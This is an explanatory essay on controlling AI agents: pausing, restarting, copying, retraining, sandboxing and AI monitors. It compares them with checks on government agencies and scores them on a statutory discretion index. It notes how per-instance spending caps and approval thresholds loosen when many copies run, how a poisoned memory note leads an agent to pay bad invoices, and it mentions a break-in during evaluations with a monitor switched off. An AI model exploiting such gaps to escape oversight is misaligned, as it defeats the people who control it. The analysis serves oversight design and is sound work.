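|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent held for review | The agent's next steps | Its orders and messages, and any other agents | The principal's settings determine what happens |
| Stay under section 705 | The legal effect of the agency's action | The agency's staff and other work | The stay usually lasts until the case ends |
| Congressional Review Act | A major regulation, for at least sixty days | The agency's staff and other work | The regulation takes effect |
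| Ninety-day period before a land sale | The sale | The department's staff and other work | The sale may go ahead |
| Lapse in funding | Most work that depends on the missing money | Existing regulations and emergency work | The shutdown continues |

### What a paused agency can still do

Furloughed officials keep thinking during a shutdown. They can read the news, worry about a deadline and talk to former colleagues. During a stay or a waiting period, staff are still at work and can prepare the agency's defence, draft a narrower regulation or try to win over members of Congress. Companies and campaigners also lobby, so Congress reviews a decision while interested people are still trying to change the outcome.

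A paused AI agent does nothing, so it can't lobby the reviewer or prepare a way around the decision. This makes pausing a more complete control than any Congress has over officials. But the agent also can't notice that a reservation is about to expire, answer a supplier's email or volunteer a fact that the reviewer has missed. An agency still monitors some events itself during a delay, while the principal of a paused agent has to assign that monitoring to someone else.

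A principal also can't pause an agent unless its developers have made this possible. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build them so that human overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The overseers decide whether to use it, and providers must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An agent that buys laptops would probably not count as high-risk, so a firm that wants a reliable way to pause one should ask about this before buying the agent.

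## Copying, restarting and retraining an agent

A paused agent normally resumes with the information and habits it had before the pause, so pausing doesn't fix a fault in the agent itself. For example, a firm's AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices might have a false note in its memory saying that one supplier's invoices never need checking. The firm has already paid three bad invoices because of the note. If the firm pauses the agent before it pays a fourth, the agent will probably pay it after resuming unless someone removes the note.

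The firm can remove the note because an AI agent is made of separate parts, and people can change most of them without changing the others.

### The parts of an agent

The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to what it reads. The agent also has instructions, a memory that carries notes from one task to the next, tools with the credentials to use them, and a current task (the conversation so far and the agent's place in the plan). Thousands of instances may run on the same weights, each with its own memory and task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also includes records such as unfinished commitments and past permissions, because these can shape what an agent does months later.

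| Part | Copying an instance | Restarting it | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The same in every copy | Stay the same | Change |
| Instructions | The same in every copy | Stay the same unless someone edits them | Stay the same, but the model may follow them differently |
| Memory | Every copy starts with the same notes | Stays or goes, as the operator chooses | Stays the same |
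| Tools and credentials | Usually the same access for every copy | Usually stay the same | Stay the same |
| Current task | The same up to the moment of copying | Goes | Usually ends before the new weights take over |
| Effects on the outside world | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The right remedy depends on where the false belief is stored. If it is only in the current conversation, a restart removes it. If it is in memory, it comes back after a restart unless someone deletes it. If it is in the model's weights, neither restarting nor deleting works. As Ding and colleagues point out, nobody can delete a fact from a model's weights the way they can delete a row from a database.

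### Restarting to clear a bad memory

To clear the false note, the firm stops the agent, saves a copy of its memory and logs, deletes the note, and starts a new instance with the same weights and instructions. Finding everything that came from the note is harder. The agent may have written a monthly summary that describes the supplier as trusted, and that summary will mislead the new instance as much as the note would. Ding and colleagues found that deletion often removes a record from one place and leaves material derived from it elsewhere. Of the 435 works they reviewed, only 27 offered any way to reverse the effects of a bad record. That count covers research rather than products, and it includes systems that can correct a stored fact but not a payment.

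The firm could instead erase the whole memory, or restore a version from before the note appeared. Either would be more thorough, but the agent would also forget useful things, such as which customers tend to send the same invoice twice. Unless someone saves a copy first, the restart also destroys the evidence of where the note came from and which payments it affected.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint in its task, with its files and conversation restored and a short summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this option finished more work than agents that carried on from the mistake. They also did better than agents that started again from the beginning with notes on their earlier attempts, so a full restart may throw away useful work.

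Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are stricter about which notes survive a return to an earlier checkpoint. Their method keeps notes that are still true after the return, such as "This program needs a newer version of the library". It discards notes such as "I have installed the newer version", because the return undoes the installation. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

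Both teams wanted to help agents finish more tasks, not to control an agent that has gone wrong. In *AgentRewind*, the agent itself writes the summary, so one that believes the supplier is trustworthy could pass that belief on to its replacement as a lesson learned. If the firm distrusts the agent's memory, someone other than the agent should decide what to keep.

### Comparing the answers of several copies

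Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies of an agent may give different answers to the same question. A firm can use this variation to check a doubtful invoice by running the case on five copies and comparing the results. The copies run in a sandbox so that they don't each pay the invoice.

Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of getting the invoice wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

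10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. But copies are the extreme case of the correlated errors that weaken a second monitor. If all five have the false note in memory, all five may approve the invoice, and the firm will be more confident in a wrong answer than it was before.

Disagreement among the copies is still useful, because it shows that the answer depends partly on chance and that a person should review the case. The firm can also make the copies differ on purpose. If the copies with the agent's memory approve the invoice and those without it refuse, the memory is the likely cause.

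### Replaying a decision with one fact changed

Replay goes further, because it can test whether a single fact affected a decision. Suppose a supplier whose bid the agent rejected complains that the agent is prejudiced against foreign firms. The firm using the agent can load a checkpoint from just before the decision, change only the supplier's country, and run the decision again.

One run of each version would prove little, since the answer might have changed by chance. If the agent rejects the bid in 70 of 100 runs with the original country and 40 of 100 with the new one, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

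√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 points. A gap more than four times its standard error is very unlikely to be chance. With ten runs of each version, the same percentages would have a standard error of about 21 points, and the firm couldn't draw much of a conclusion.

The replay also has to hold everything else fixed, which is difficult. The agent should read the web pages and tool results recorded at the time, because the live ones may have changed. AgentRewind restores past results from its log because running the old steps again could repeat their effects on outside services. The supplier's country may also appear in its address, currency and bank details, and a replay that changes only one of these gives the agent an inconsistent bid. The developer may also have withdrawn the version of the model that made the decision.

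Even a careful replay shows only that the country affected the agent's decision. To find out whether the agent was prejudiced or was making a reasonable allowance for shipping costs, the firm would have to run another replay with the shipping costs changed.

### Restoring the agent does not undo what it did

Deleting the false note does not recover the money paid on the three bad invoices. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into what it knows and what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's earlier knowledge by cutting off the later part of the record, but how far it can undo the changes in the world depends on the actions the agent took.

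Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Zhai and colleagues call booking a ticket compensable, because the agent can cancel but may have to pay a fee. A settled payment is irreversible. They argue that a cleverer agent can't escape these limits once it has acted, and that only different tools can help, such as a booking service that allows free cancellation.

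Several recent systems try to undo an agent's actions automatically. *POLAR* (2026) describes two, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM, from 2025, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records the actions taken in each batch of work, and a separate undo agent can reverse the batch, depending on a score for the problem's severity. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also works backwards from the latest action, but it uses a log rather than a language model to work out what to undo. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if a firm cancels an order before calling off the delivery, the goods may still arrive.

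All of this requires outside services to offer a way to reverse actions. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services provide an "undo" for each of their functions and state its conditions each time the function is used. Some services would allow an undo only for a limited time, and some would reverse the action without refunding the payment. If one service relies on several others, the earliest of their deadlines would apply to the whole action.

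*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many of the tools agents can use have effects that can be undone. It rates 536 tools and puts 115 of the 203 that do more than read information in the least reversible of five classes. The ratings are drafts and probably overstate reversibility. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 of the rest were less reversible. The finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible doesn't contradict this, because it counts actions rather than tools, and agents may mostly use tools whose effects are easy to undo.

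Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or agent restoring it must be able to do so without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition once an outsider reads it, even if the sender can delete it from the server.

Undoing an agent's changes can also cause new damage. In one set of tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits a colleague had made in the meantime. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. A firm that checked only whether the file looked as it did before the agent touched it would count the restoration as a success, even though it had erased the colleague's work.

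Commercial products make some of these distinctions too. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code restore their files, their conversation with the agent, or both. This doesn't undo changes the agent made to files by running shell commands, and it usually doesn't undo changes by helper agents. By default, a session's saved files are deleted about thirty days after the last one was saved. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control for anything permanent, but version control can't reverse a payment.

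### Retraining the model

If new instances with clean memories keep making the same mistake, the cause is probably in the instructions or the weights. The firm would normally try new instructions first, because they take little work and are easy to reverse. Retraining changes the weights, usually by giving the model more examples or rewards. A firm that rents a model may have to ask the developer to retrain it.

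*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence that retraining can correct a known fault. The researchers had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, invented claims, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could see one another's scores and build on them for up to 48 hours.

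A separate program scored the retrained models on several tests of the behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test was hidden from them entirely. The best methods improved on the original model for all ten behaviours, including on the hidden test, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

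In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had not been through most of Anthropic's usual training against bad behaviour. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that these figures cover only the ten behaviours they measured.

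The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that trial and error can correct a fault when there is a good test for it. The quality of the test matters a lot, because when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

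The study also suggests that retraining easily changes more than the behaviour it targets. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For three of the seven behaviours that the human researchers worked on, none of their proposals both passed this check and scored above zero, which required an improvement on every test of the behaviour. Correcting one kind of bad behaviour can also make another worse, so in the Opus trial Chen and colleagues rejected any change that significantly worsened any of the ten behaviours. Retraining may still have harmed abilities that nobody tested.

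At the firm with the invoice agent, a model retrained to be more suspicious might catch more fraud but also reject legitimate invoices with unusual formatting. Unlike a restart, which affects one instance, retraining changes every instance that uses the new weights, including those that were working well. The developer can restore the old weights if it kept them, but only after someone notices the problem.

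People may not notice a fault in an agent for a long time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on making AI systems safe could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor AI agents spot. They are mainly concerned about work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests partly to avoid this problem, so their success is weak evidence about faults that have no good test.

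### How copying enlarges authority

Copying an agent can also weaken the limits on it. Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent a spending cap of $1,000 and then runs 50 instances to clear a backlog. If the cap applies to each instance, the most they can spend together is

50 instances × $1,000 = $50,000

and no instance has broken its limit. Other controls loosen in the same way. If the firm requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000, fifty payments of $1,000 will never reach a manager. A credential that expires after an hour allows fifty hours of work if fifty instances use it at once. Nobody has to intend any of this, since a firm may have set its software to start more instances whenever the queue gets long.

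The simplest remedy is to cap the instances' total spending. All fifty instances could draw on one account that holds $1,000, provided the account checks and deducts each payment in a single step, so that two instances can't spend the same money. Dividing the cap equally would give each instance $20, which might be too little to buy anything. The firm should also decide how many instances may run and who may start them.

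Government has a similar practice called subdelegation, in which the head of an agency hands authority to subordinates. *Subdelegating Powers* (Nou 2017) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission had more than 376 rules passing its authority to staff, and that the Environmental Protection Agency once counted over 500 such grants. If an agency head let fifty officials each approve $1,000, their limits would add up to $50,000, just as the limits on a firm's instances add up. But the money Congress provides caps the whole agency's spending, however many officials share it. An agency also needs time and a budget to hire fifty officials, whereas a firm can start fifty instances in moments.

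Nou argues that agency heads subdelegate partly to motivate subordinates who know more than they do. An official has more reason to study a problem if the boss has promised not to overrule the answer. Copying an agent adds no expertise, because each copy starts with the same knowledge as the original. But subdelegations and copies both tend to outlast their purpose. Subdelegations stay in force after a change of administration until someone repeals them, and a forgotten copy may keep using its credentials.

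### Second opinions and fresh starts in government

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplicate agencies against reformers who saw them as waste. Engineers put spare parts in aircraft so that one failure does not cause a crash, and Landau argued that overlapping agencies could make government more reliable for the same reason. Two agencies are less likely to fail together than two copies of an AI agent, because they have different staff and histories. But replay is possible because the copies are identical. If someone changes one fact in what a copy is given, and it consistently answers differently from the other copy, that change must be the reason. Disagreements between duplicate agencies are much harder to explain because the agencies differ in so many ways.

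Congress can abolish an agency and create a new one, which seems similar to restarting an agent. Estimates of how often agencies end differ. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organisations from 1923 still existed fifty years later. David Lewis reported in 2002 that 62% of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. The two studies covered different agencies, and Kaufman's method missed any that began and ended between his two dates, so agencies are probably less durable than his figure suggests.

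Abolishing an agency does not erase what its staff know. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Much of the new commission's staff came from the old one and brought their experience with them. This was presumably desirable, since the country still needed people who understood reactors, but they could also have brought bad habits.

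Courts can set an agency's decision aside, which is closer to undoing an action than to restarting an agent. The decision loses its legal force, although companies don't recover what they have already spent complying with it. The court often sends the matter back to the same agency, whose officials remember what they wanted the first time and may not consider it afresh. After the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons in the first *Chenery* case, in 1943, the commission reached the same result for different, perhaps better, reasons. The Court upheld that second decision in 1947.

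Appointing new officials is the nearest thing to retraining, because it changes an agency's judgement but not its legal powers. It has similar side effects, since a President who picks an administrator for her views on air pollution also gets her views on pesticides. The career staff remain, and they keep any authority that earlier heads delegated to them.

None of these gives Congress the same official without the memory of the last attempt. A person's judgement and memories are in the same brain, and nobody can erase the memories and keep the judgement. An official who retries a bad decision remembers the first attempt and has a reputation to defend, while a replacement may know nothing of that attempt but will also judge differently. A retrial has the same limitation, since the second jury may not know about the first verdict but consists of different people.

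An AI agent's weights and its memory are separate files, so a principal can clear the memory and restart the agent with the same weights. The principal can then investigate whether a bad decision came from the agent's judgement or from what it had read, which Congress can only guess at when an official fails. The new instance may still find traces of the last attempt in a shared folder or an old email. If the developer has since trained the model on records of that attempt, some of the memory is also in the weights, and a restart will not clear it.

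## Scoring these controls with the fourteen statutory categories

Sandboxes, monitors, pauses and restarts all give a principal more control over an AI agent, but whether they lower its discretion score depends on how the coder (the person who does the scoring) classifies them.

Nobody seems to have published scores of this kind for AI agents, although a limited search could have missed some. The closest studies measure something else. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2024) use language models to apply Epstein and O'Halloran's definitions to legal texts. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates how far people could delegate the tasks of various occupations to AI agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures which tasks people do delegate, using their descriptions of agents they have set up. Michael and Roesner (2026) come nearer to constraints in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, which classifies the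 ways users give agents permission to act but doesn't turn the classification into a score.

This section has to use an invented example instead of real data. The example can show how the arithmetic works and where coders would disagree, but not how much discretion real agents have.

### A purchasing agent with five ordinary constraints

Suppose a firm's purchasing director sets up an AI agent with twenty permissions. Eight only let it read information, such as stock levels and past orders. The other twelve let it change something outside itself. It can place, change and cancel orders, pay invoices, claim refunds, email suppliers and book deliveries. It can also edit the stock records, the accounts ledger, the supplier list, the delivery calendar and the staff's purchase requests.

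The coder counts each permission as a major provision and counts the twelve as delegations, so r is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

The director also attaches five constraints: a monthly budget cap, a credential that expires at the end of the quarter, sign-off by the finance manager for large orders, a weekly report, and written rules for choosing a supplier. Each belongs to a different statutory category, so f is 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.357, and

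d = 0.6 − 0.6 × 5/14 ≈ 0.386

This is more than twice the average of 0.18 for Epstein and O'Halloran's laws, but it doesn't mean that the agent has twice the freedom of a typical agency. *Congressional Quarterly*'s summaries determined what counted as a major provision of a law, whereas the software's designer decides how finely to divide an agent's permissions. If the designer merged the eight reading permissions into one, r would rise to 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92, and d would rise to 0.59, although the agent could do nothing new. Coders would need a fixed rule for dividing permissions before they could compare two agents, let alone an agent and a law.

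### Strict and loose coding

The firm now adds an AI monitor, a pause function, the option to restart the agent, and a sandbox. The sandbox works differently from the other three, so we will consider it after them.

A strict coder gives points only for devices on the original list, which doesn't include monitors, pauses or restarts, so d stays at 0.386. A loose coder also gives a point for anything that does roughly the same job as a listed device. The monitor then counts as direct oversight, because it reviews what the agent does, and the pause counts as a legislative veto, because the director can stop the agent without anyone else's agreement. The restart still fits no category. The two extra points raise f to 7 ÷ 14 and lower d to 0.30.

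The loose coder has a fairly good case for counting the monitor as direct oversight. Direct oversight requires a review by an outsider, and a separate AI system that reports to the director is arguably an outsider. If the coder accepts the monitor and nothing else, f is 6 ÷ 14 and d is 0.343.

But many monitors do more than report. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model. A monitor that must clear each action belongs under "executive action required", but the purchasing agent already has its point in that category for the finance manager's sign-off, so the monitor doesn't change the score. As a result, a monitor that only writes reports lowers the score to 0.343, while one that can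 block every payment leaves it at 0.386. The stronger control should lower the score more, but the rules give the opposite result even when the coder follows them correctly.

The pause is harder to categorize because the power to make an agent wait doesn't determine what happens afterwards. Epstein and O'Halloran's list separates approval from consultation. An agency that must consult has to hear someone out but may then do what it planned, whereas an agency that needs approval can't act without it. The list also separates approval by Congress from a veto by Congress. These distinctions give four results for a held purchase.

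| What happens to the held purchase | Closest statutory category |
|---|---|
| It waits until the director approves it | Legislative action required |
| It goes ahead after an hour unless the director cancels it | Legislative veto |
| The agent must ask for the director's comments but makes the decision itself | Consultation requirements |
| The director can delay it but has no power to cancel or approve it | None |

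The loose coder is therefore right about the pause only if the director can also cancel the purchase. Even then, the director can veto only a purchase that the agent has chosen but not yet made.

Under the original rules, a power counts whether or not anyone uses it, so a cancel button the director never presses earns a point, as an unused legislative veto did. But a veto clause is in force from the day the law takes effect, while a firm can have a monitor and leave it switched off, as OpenAI did in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A coder working from a product brochure would give a point for a control that wasn't running.

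Settings can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for further input. Such an agent might need approval for an action in March but not in June. An AI agent's score therefore needs a date, whereas a score for a statute can last for years because the constraints stay the same until Congress amends the statute.

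If a vendor builds the same cancel button into all its agents, a coder could treat it as background, like the Administrative Procedure Act, and give it no point. That does no harm when comparing the vendor's customers with one another, but it would hide a real difference between vendors if another vendor's agents lack the button.

### A sandbox changes what the firm delegates

A coder might count the sandbox as one more constraint, which would lower d by one fourteenth of r, from 0.386 to 0.343. But d would fall by the same amount whether the sandbox confined one of the twelve outside actions or all of them, because the coder records only whether a constraint is present.

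The sandbox should be scored as a reduction in the delegation count. The twelve permissions counted as delegations because they let the agent change something outside itself, and an action on a copy does not. Suppose the sandbox confines eight of the twelve. The agent edits copies of the five sets of records, and its order changes, cancellations and refund claims become drafts. It can still place orders, pay invoices, email suppliers and book deliveries for real. Then r is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, and with the original five constraints d is 0.129. If the sandbox confines all twelve actions, r and d are both zero.

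| Controls the coder counts | r | f | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original constraints | 0.6 | 5/14 | 0.386 |
| The same, plus a monitor that reports | 0.6 | 6/14 | 0.343 |
| The same, plus the monitor and the pause | 0.6 | 7/14 | 0.300 |
| Five constraints, eight actions confined | 0.2 | 5/14 | 0.129 |
| Five constraints, monitor and pause, eight actions confined | 0.2 | 7/14 | 0.100 |
| All twelve actions confined | 0 | Any | 0 |

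Confining eight actions lowers the original score three times as much as the monitor and the pause combined. The calculation assumes that the confined actions stay on the list of twenty, since the agent can still perform them on copies. A coder who removed them would get an r of 4 ÷ 12 and a d of 0.214, so the treatment of confined actions also needs a rule.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses a similar idea. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take on its own authority. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. Confining an action removes it from the envelope. But the envelope also depends on procedural conditions, so it combines delegation and constraint, which Epstein and O'Halloran treat separately. In one version, the required confidence that an action meets the conditions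 can rise, but cannot fall, as the action's severity increases. The index does not adjust for severity, so the purchasing agent's score drops by two thirds even though the agent can still place orders and pay for them, the permissions most likely to lose the firm money.

A real system helps show a further weakness of including the sandbox in the delegation count. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because doing so could change the agent's own permission settings. They always need the user's confirmation to submit a workflow.

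Asking leaves the permission in place, so a coder would count it as a constraint. If the platform's developers had blocked those writes instead, the coder would have lowered r. The choice greatly affects the purchasing agent's score. If the director had required the finance manager's sign-off for the eight actions instead of confining them, r would have stayed at 0.6, and d at 0.386 because the sign-off category already had its point. Yet a refund claim that waits in a sandbox for someone to release it is very similar to one that waits for sign-off. The gap between 0.129 and 0.386 makes sense for work the agent does freely on a copy that nobody ever releases, but it is much harder to defend when every confined action ends as a draft waiting for approval.

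A score of zero can also mislead. When a law delegates nothing, Congress keeps the decision. But if the purchasing agent drafts every order and the director accepts every draft, the agent has in effect decided what the firm buys. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that chooses which options to present can gain real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off. The discretion index measures formal authority for both agencies and AI agents.

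### Restarts, copies and the question of what to score

A restart changes what the agent remembers but not what it may do, so it changes neither r nor f. Time limits are the closest category, since a restart ends an instance's work, but a time limit ends the authority itself, and the instance that starts after a restart has the same twenty permissions as the one it replaced. Retraining also leaves r and f unchanged. It resembles an appointment, but the statutory category covers limits on the executive's power to appoint, and a firm that retrains its agent is using a power of its own.

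Copying changes the score only if the agent can start copies of itself. That ability is a further permission to change something outside itself, so r becomes 13 ÷ 21 and d rises slightly, to 0.398. If the firm starts the copies, the agent's permissions don't change, so fifty instances still score 0.386 each, and so does their average. Adding the scores gives 19.3, which has no meaning on a scale that ends at 1.

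The coder has to decide whether to score the model, a single instance, or the whole deployment, meaning the permissions and limits that one principal sets and every instance that runs under them.

Epstein and O'Halloran scored laws rather than agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency acts under many laws, and each would have its own d. For an AI agent, the score should therefore apply to whatever grants the authority, not to the model. A model has no permissions until someone connects it to tools, and the same model might answer questions on one firm's website and pay invoices at another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the related argument that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is without changing its capabilities.

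An instance has permissions, but scoring one instance leaves out the others, so the deployment is the best unit to score. A deployment's settings are the nearest thing an agent has to a statute, and researchers can study them in large numbers. *Who Delegates to AI?* builds its index from descriptions of configured agents because a configuration shows that somebody has committed a task to AI, which a chatbot conversation rarely does.

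Scoring the deployment also shows some of the effect of copying. A $1,000 cap on each instance doesn't limit the deployment's total spending if the firm can start any number of instances, so a coder would have to record that the deployment has no spending limit. The purchasing agent's f would then fall to 4 ÷ 14 and d would rise to 0.429. If the coder scored the instance instead, the cap would count as a spending limit and d would stay at 0.386.

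It isn't always clear where a deployment ends. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies, and uses an outside network-mapping service. Months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can tell which AI system authorised it.

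Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, which they think the law will need to punish or reward the systems themselves. The discretion index requires only thin identification, because it measures what a principal has handed over, regardless of the agent's goals. But even thin identification is difficult in their story. The mapping service works under permissions granted by its own operator, so a score for the household's deployment would omit the part of the system that may have caused the damage.

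### What the old list preserves and what it leaves out

The best reason to keep the fourteen categories is that coders can then score agencies and AI agents on the same scale. A point for reporting requirements means that the delegate must report, whether it is a trade office or a piece of software. If coders could add controls of their own choosing, two studies of the same agent would soon produce scores that nobody could compare. *The Delegation Divide* addresses a similar problem by giving its index a date and a version number, so that people can compare later releases with the first.

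A fixed list would also suit automated coding. The language models that Anastasopoulos and Lian use on legal texts could in principle code agents' settings too, applying the same definitions to thousands of texts and settings. Researchers would have to keep the models' instructions constant, because wording can affect the scores. In a pilot for *The Delegation Divide*, a standard set of instructions that described the rating model as an agent with tools raised its average ratings.

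Scores are already not fully comparable across laws. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) note in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* that researchers who applied the index to European law used twelve categories. A law with six kinds of constraint has an f of 0.5 on the European list and 0.43 on the American one. Scholars evidently thought the index worth applying in a new setting even if the scores became less comparable.

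The most serious complaint against the old list is that the score leaves out the controls that bind an AI agent most. Suppose one firm writes all five of the purchasing agent's constraints into the agent's instructions and relies on it to obey them. Another firm gives an agent the same twenty permissions and none of the five constraints, but a monitor checks every action and can stop the agent at once. A strict coder gives the first agent 0.386 and the second 0.6, though most people would trust the second arrangement more with their money.

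Michael and Roesner found that deterministic enforcement, in which software applies a permission by fixed rules, is prominent in research on agent permissions but nearly absent from the five commercial agents they examined. Someone scoring these controls who sees a spending limit in an agent's settings therefore can't assume that anything enforces it.

The index arguably leaves out much of what constrains agencies too. But two AI agents, unlike two American agencies, may share no background controls, so the omitted controls could account for most of the difference between them.

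The score also doesn't show how widely a constraint applies. It rests on what Franchino and colleagues call the "toolbox perspective", in which legislators pick from a fixed set of tools and a tool they use once counts as applying to the whole law. Under the rival "design perspective", legislators attach as many constraints as they like to particular provisions, so a researcher should count each use and divide the total by the number of major provisions.

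Scores based on the kinds of constraint in a law can differ widely from scores based on their frequency. European directives on nurses and midwives contained many detailed rules about training, all in one category, so they scored 0.08 by kinds and 0.36 to 0.38 by frequency. A regulation on infrastructure funding used seven kinds about once each and scored 0.58 by kinds but 0.08 by frequency. Across major European laws, the two measures had a correlation of 0.70 for constraints on the European Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. Franchino and colleagues conclude that frequency is the more valid measure of how far legislators meant to constrain the people carrying out a law.

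If each of the purchasing agent's five constraints applies to one permission, the frequency ratio is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If the director extends the sign-off rule to all twelve outside actions, the ratio rises to 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. In Epstein and O'Halloran's index, f remains 5 ÷ 14 and d remains 0.386, although the agent now needs sign-off even to email a supplier.

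## Adding new categories to the index

A coder who follows the old rules gives no credit for a monitor that can block every payment if the finance manager already approves the large ones, and never gives credit for restarts. The simplest fix is to add the missing controls to the list. Epstein and O'Halloran called their own list "not exhaustive", so they would have had little reason to object.

### Four more categories

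Suppose a coder adds these.

| New category | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Software limits which files, sites and accounts the agent's actions can affect |
| AI monitoring | A separate AI system reviews the agent's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them |
| Pausing | Someone can halt the agent in the middle of a task and resume it later |
| Control of the agent's state | The principal can copy the agent, restart it or have it retrained |

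The purchasing agent scored 0.386 with an r of 0.6 and five of the fourteen constraints. If it also has all four new controls, it has nine of eighteen, and

d = 0.6 − 0.6 × 9/18 = 0.30

This seems fair for an agent with four further controls. But for an agent with only the original five, f falls from 5 ÷ 14 to 5 ÷ 18, so its score rises to 0.433 although the agent hasn't changed. Adding a monitor raises f to 6 ÷ 18 and lowers the score to 0.40, which is still above the original score. A longer list lowers an agent's score only if the agent has a larger share of the new categories than it had of the old ones. This agent had 36% of the old ones, so it needs at least two of the new four.

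The same thing would happen to agencies. Constraints take about 0.101 off the average law's delegation ratio of 0.284, which leaves 0.183. On a list of eighteen they would take off only 14/18 as much, and the average would rise to about 0.205 without Congress amending a single law. (This assumes that none of the 257 laws contains any of the new controls.)

These shifts mislead only when somebody compares a score from the new list with one from the old, such as 0.433 with the published average of 0.18. A researcher can prevent this by publishing both versions.

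The number of new categories is harder to defend. Copying, restarting and retraining share a row in the table, but a coder could just as easily give each its own row, which would bring the list to twenty categories. An agent with only the five original constraints would then score 0.45, and one with everything would score 0.27. A vendor that wanted its product to look tightly controlled could therefore argue for splitting whichever categories the product satisfies. The old list had this weakness too, but scholars with no stake in the scores had already described many of its entries.

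A sandbox also lowers r if the coder treats actions on a copy as undelegated, so giving it a point as well would count it twice. If a sandbox confines eight of the purchasing agent's twelve outside actions, r is 0.2. With all nine points, d is 0.10. If the coder drops the sandbox from the list, the agent has eight of seventeen points and d is 0.106. The double counting hardly changes d here, which shows that one category has little effect compared with a change in r. The rest of this section keeps r at 0.6.

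### A separate ratio for technical controls

Another repair leaves the fourteen categories alone and gives technical controls a ratio of their own, t, the share of the four that the coder finds:

d = r × (1 − f) × (1 − t)

An agent with none of the four technical controls keeps its score of 0.386, so it remains comparable with every law that Epstein and O'Halloran scored. One control lowers the score to 0.289, two to 0.193 and three to 0.096. An agent with all four scores zero, although it can still place orders and pay invoices.

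The original index has the same flaw in principle, because a law with all fourteen categories would score zero however much authority it delegated. The problem never came up because no law in the sample had more than twelve. Meeting all four categories is much easier than meeting all fourteen. Claude Code already offers a sandbox, an automated check on the agent's actions, a way to interrupt it and a way to return to an earlier checkpoint. An agent with all of these turned on would score zero for discretion even if it were rewriting the company's software.

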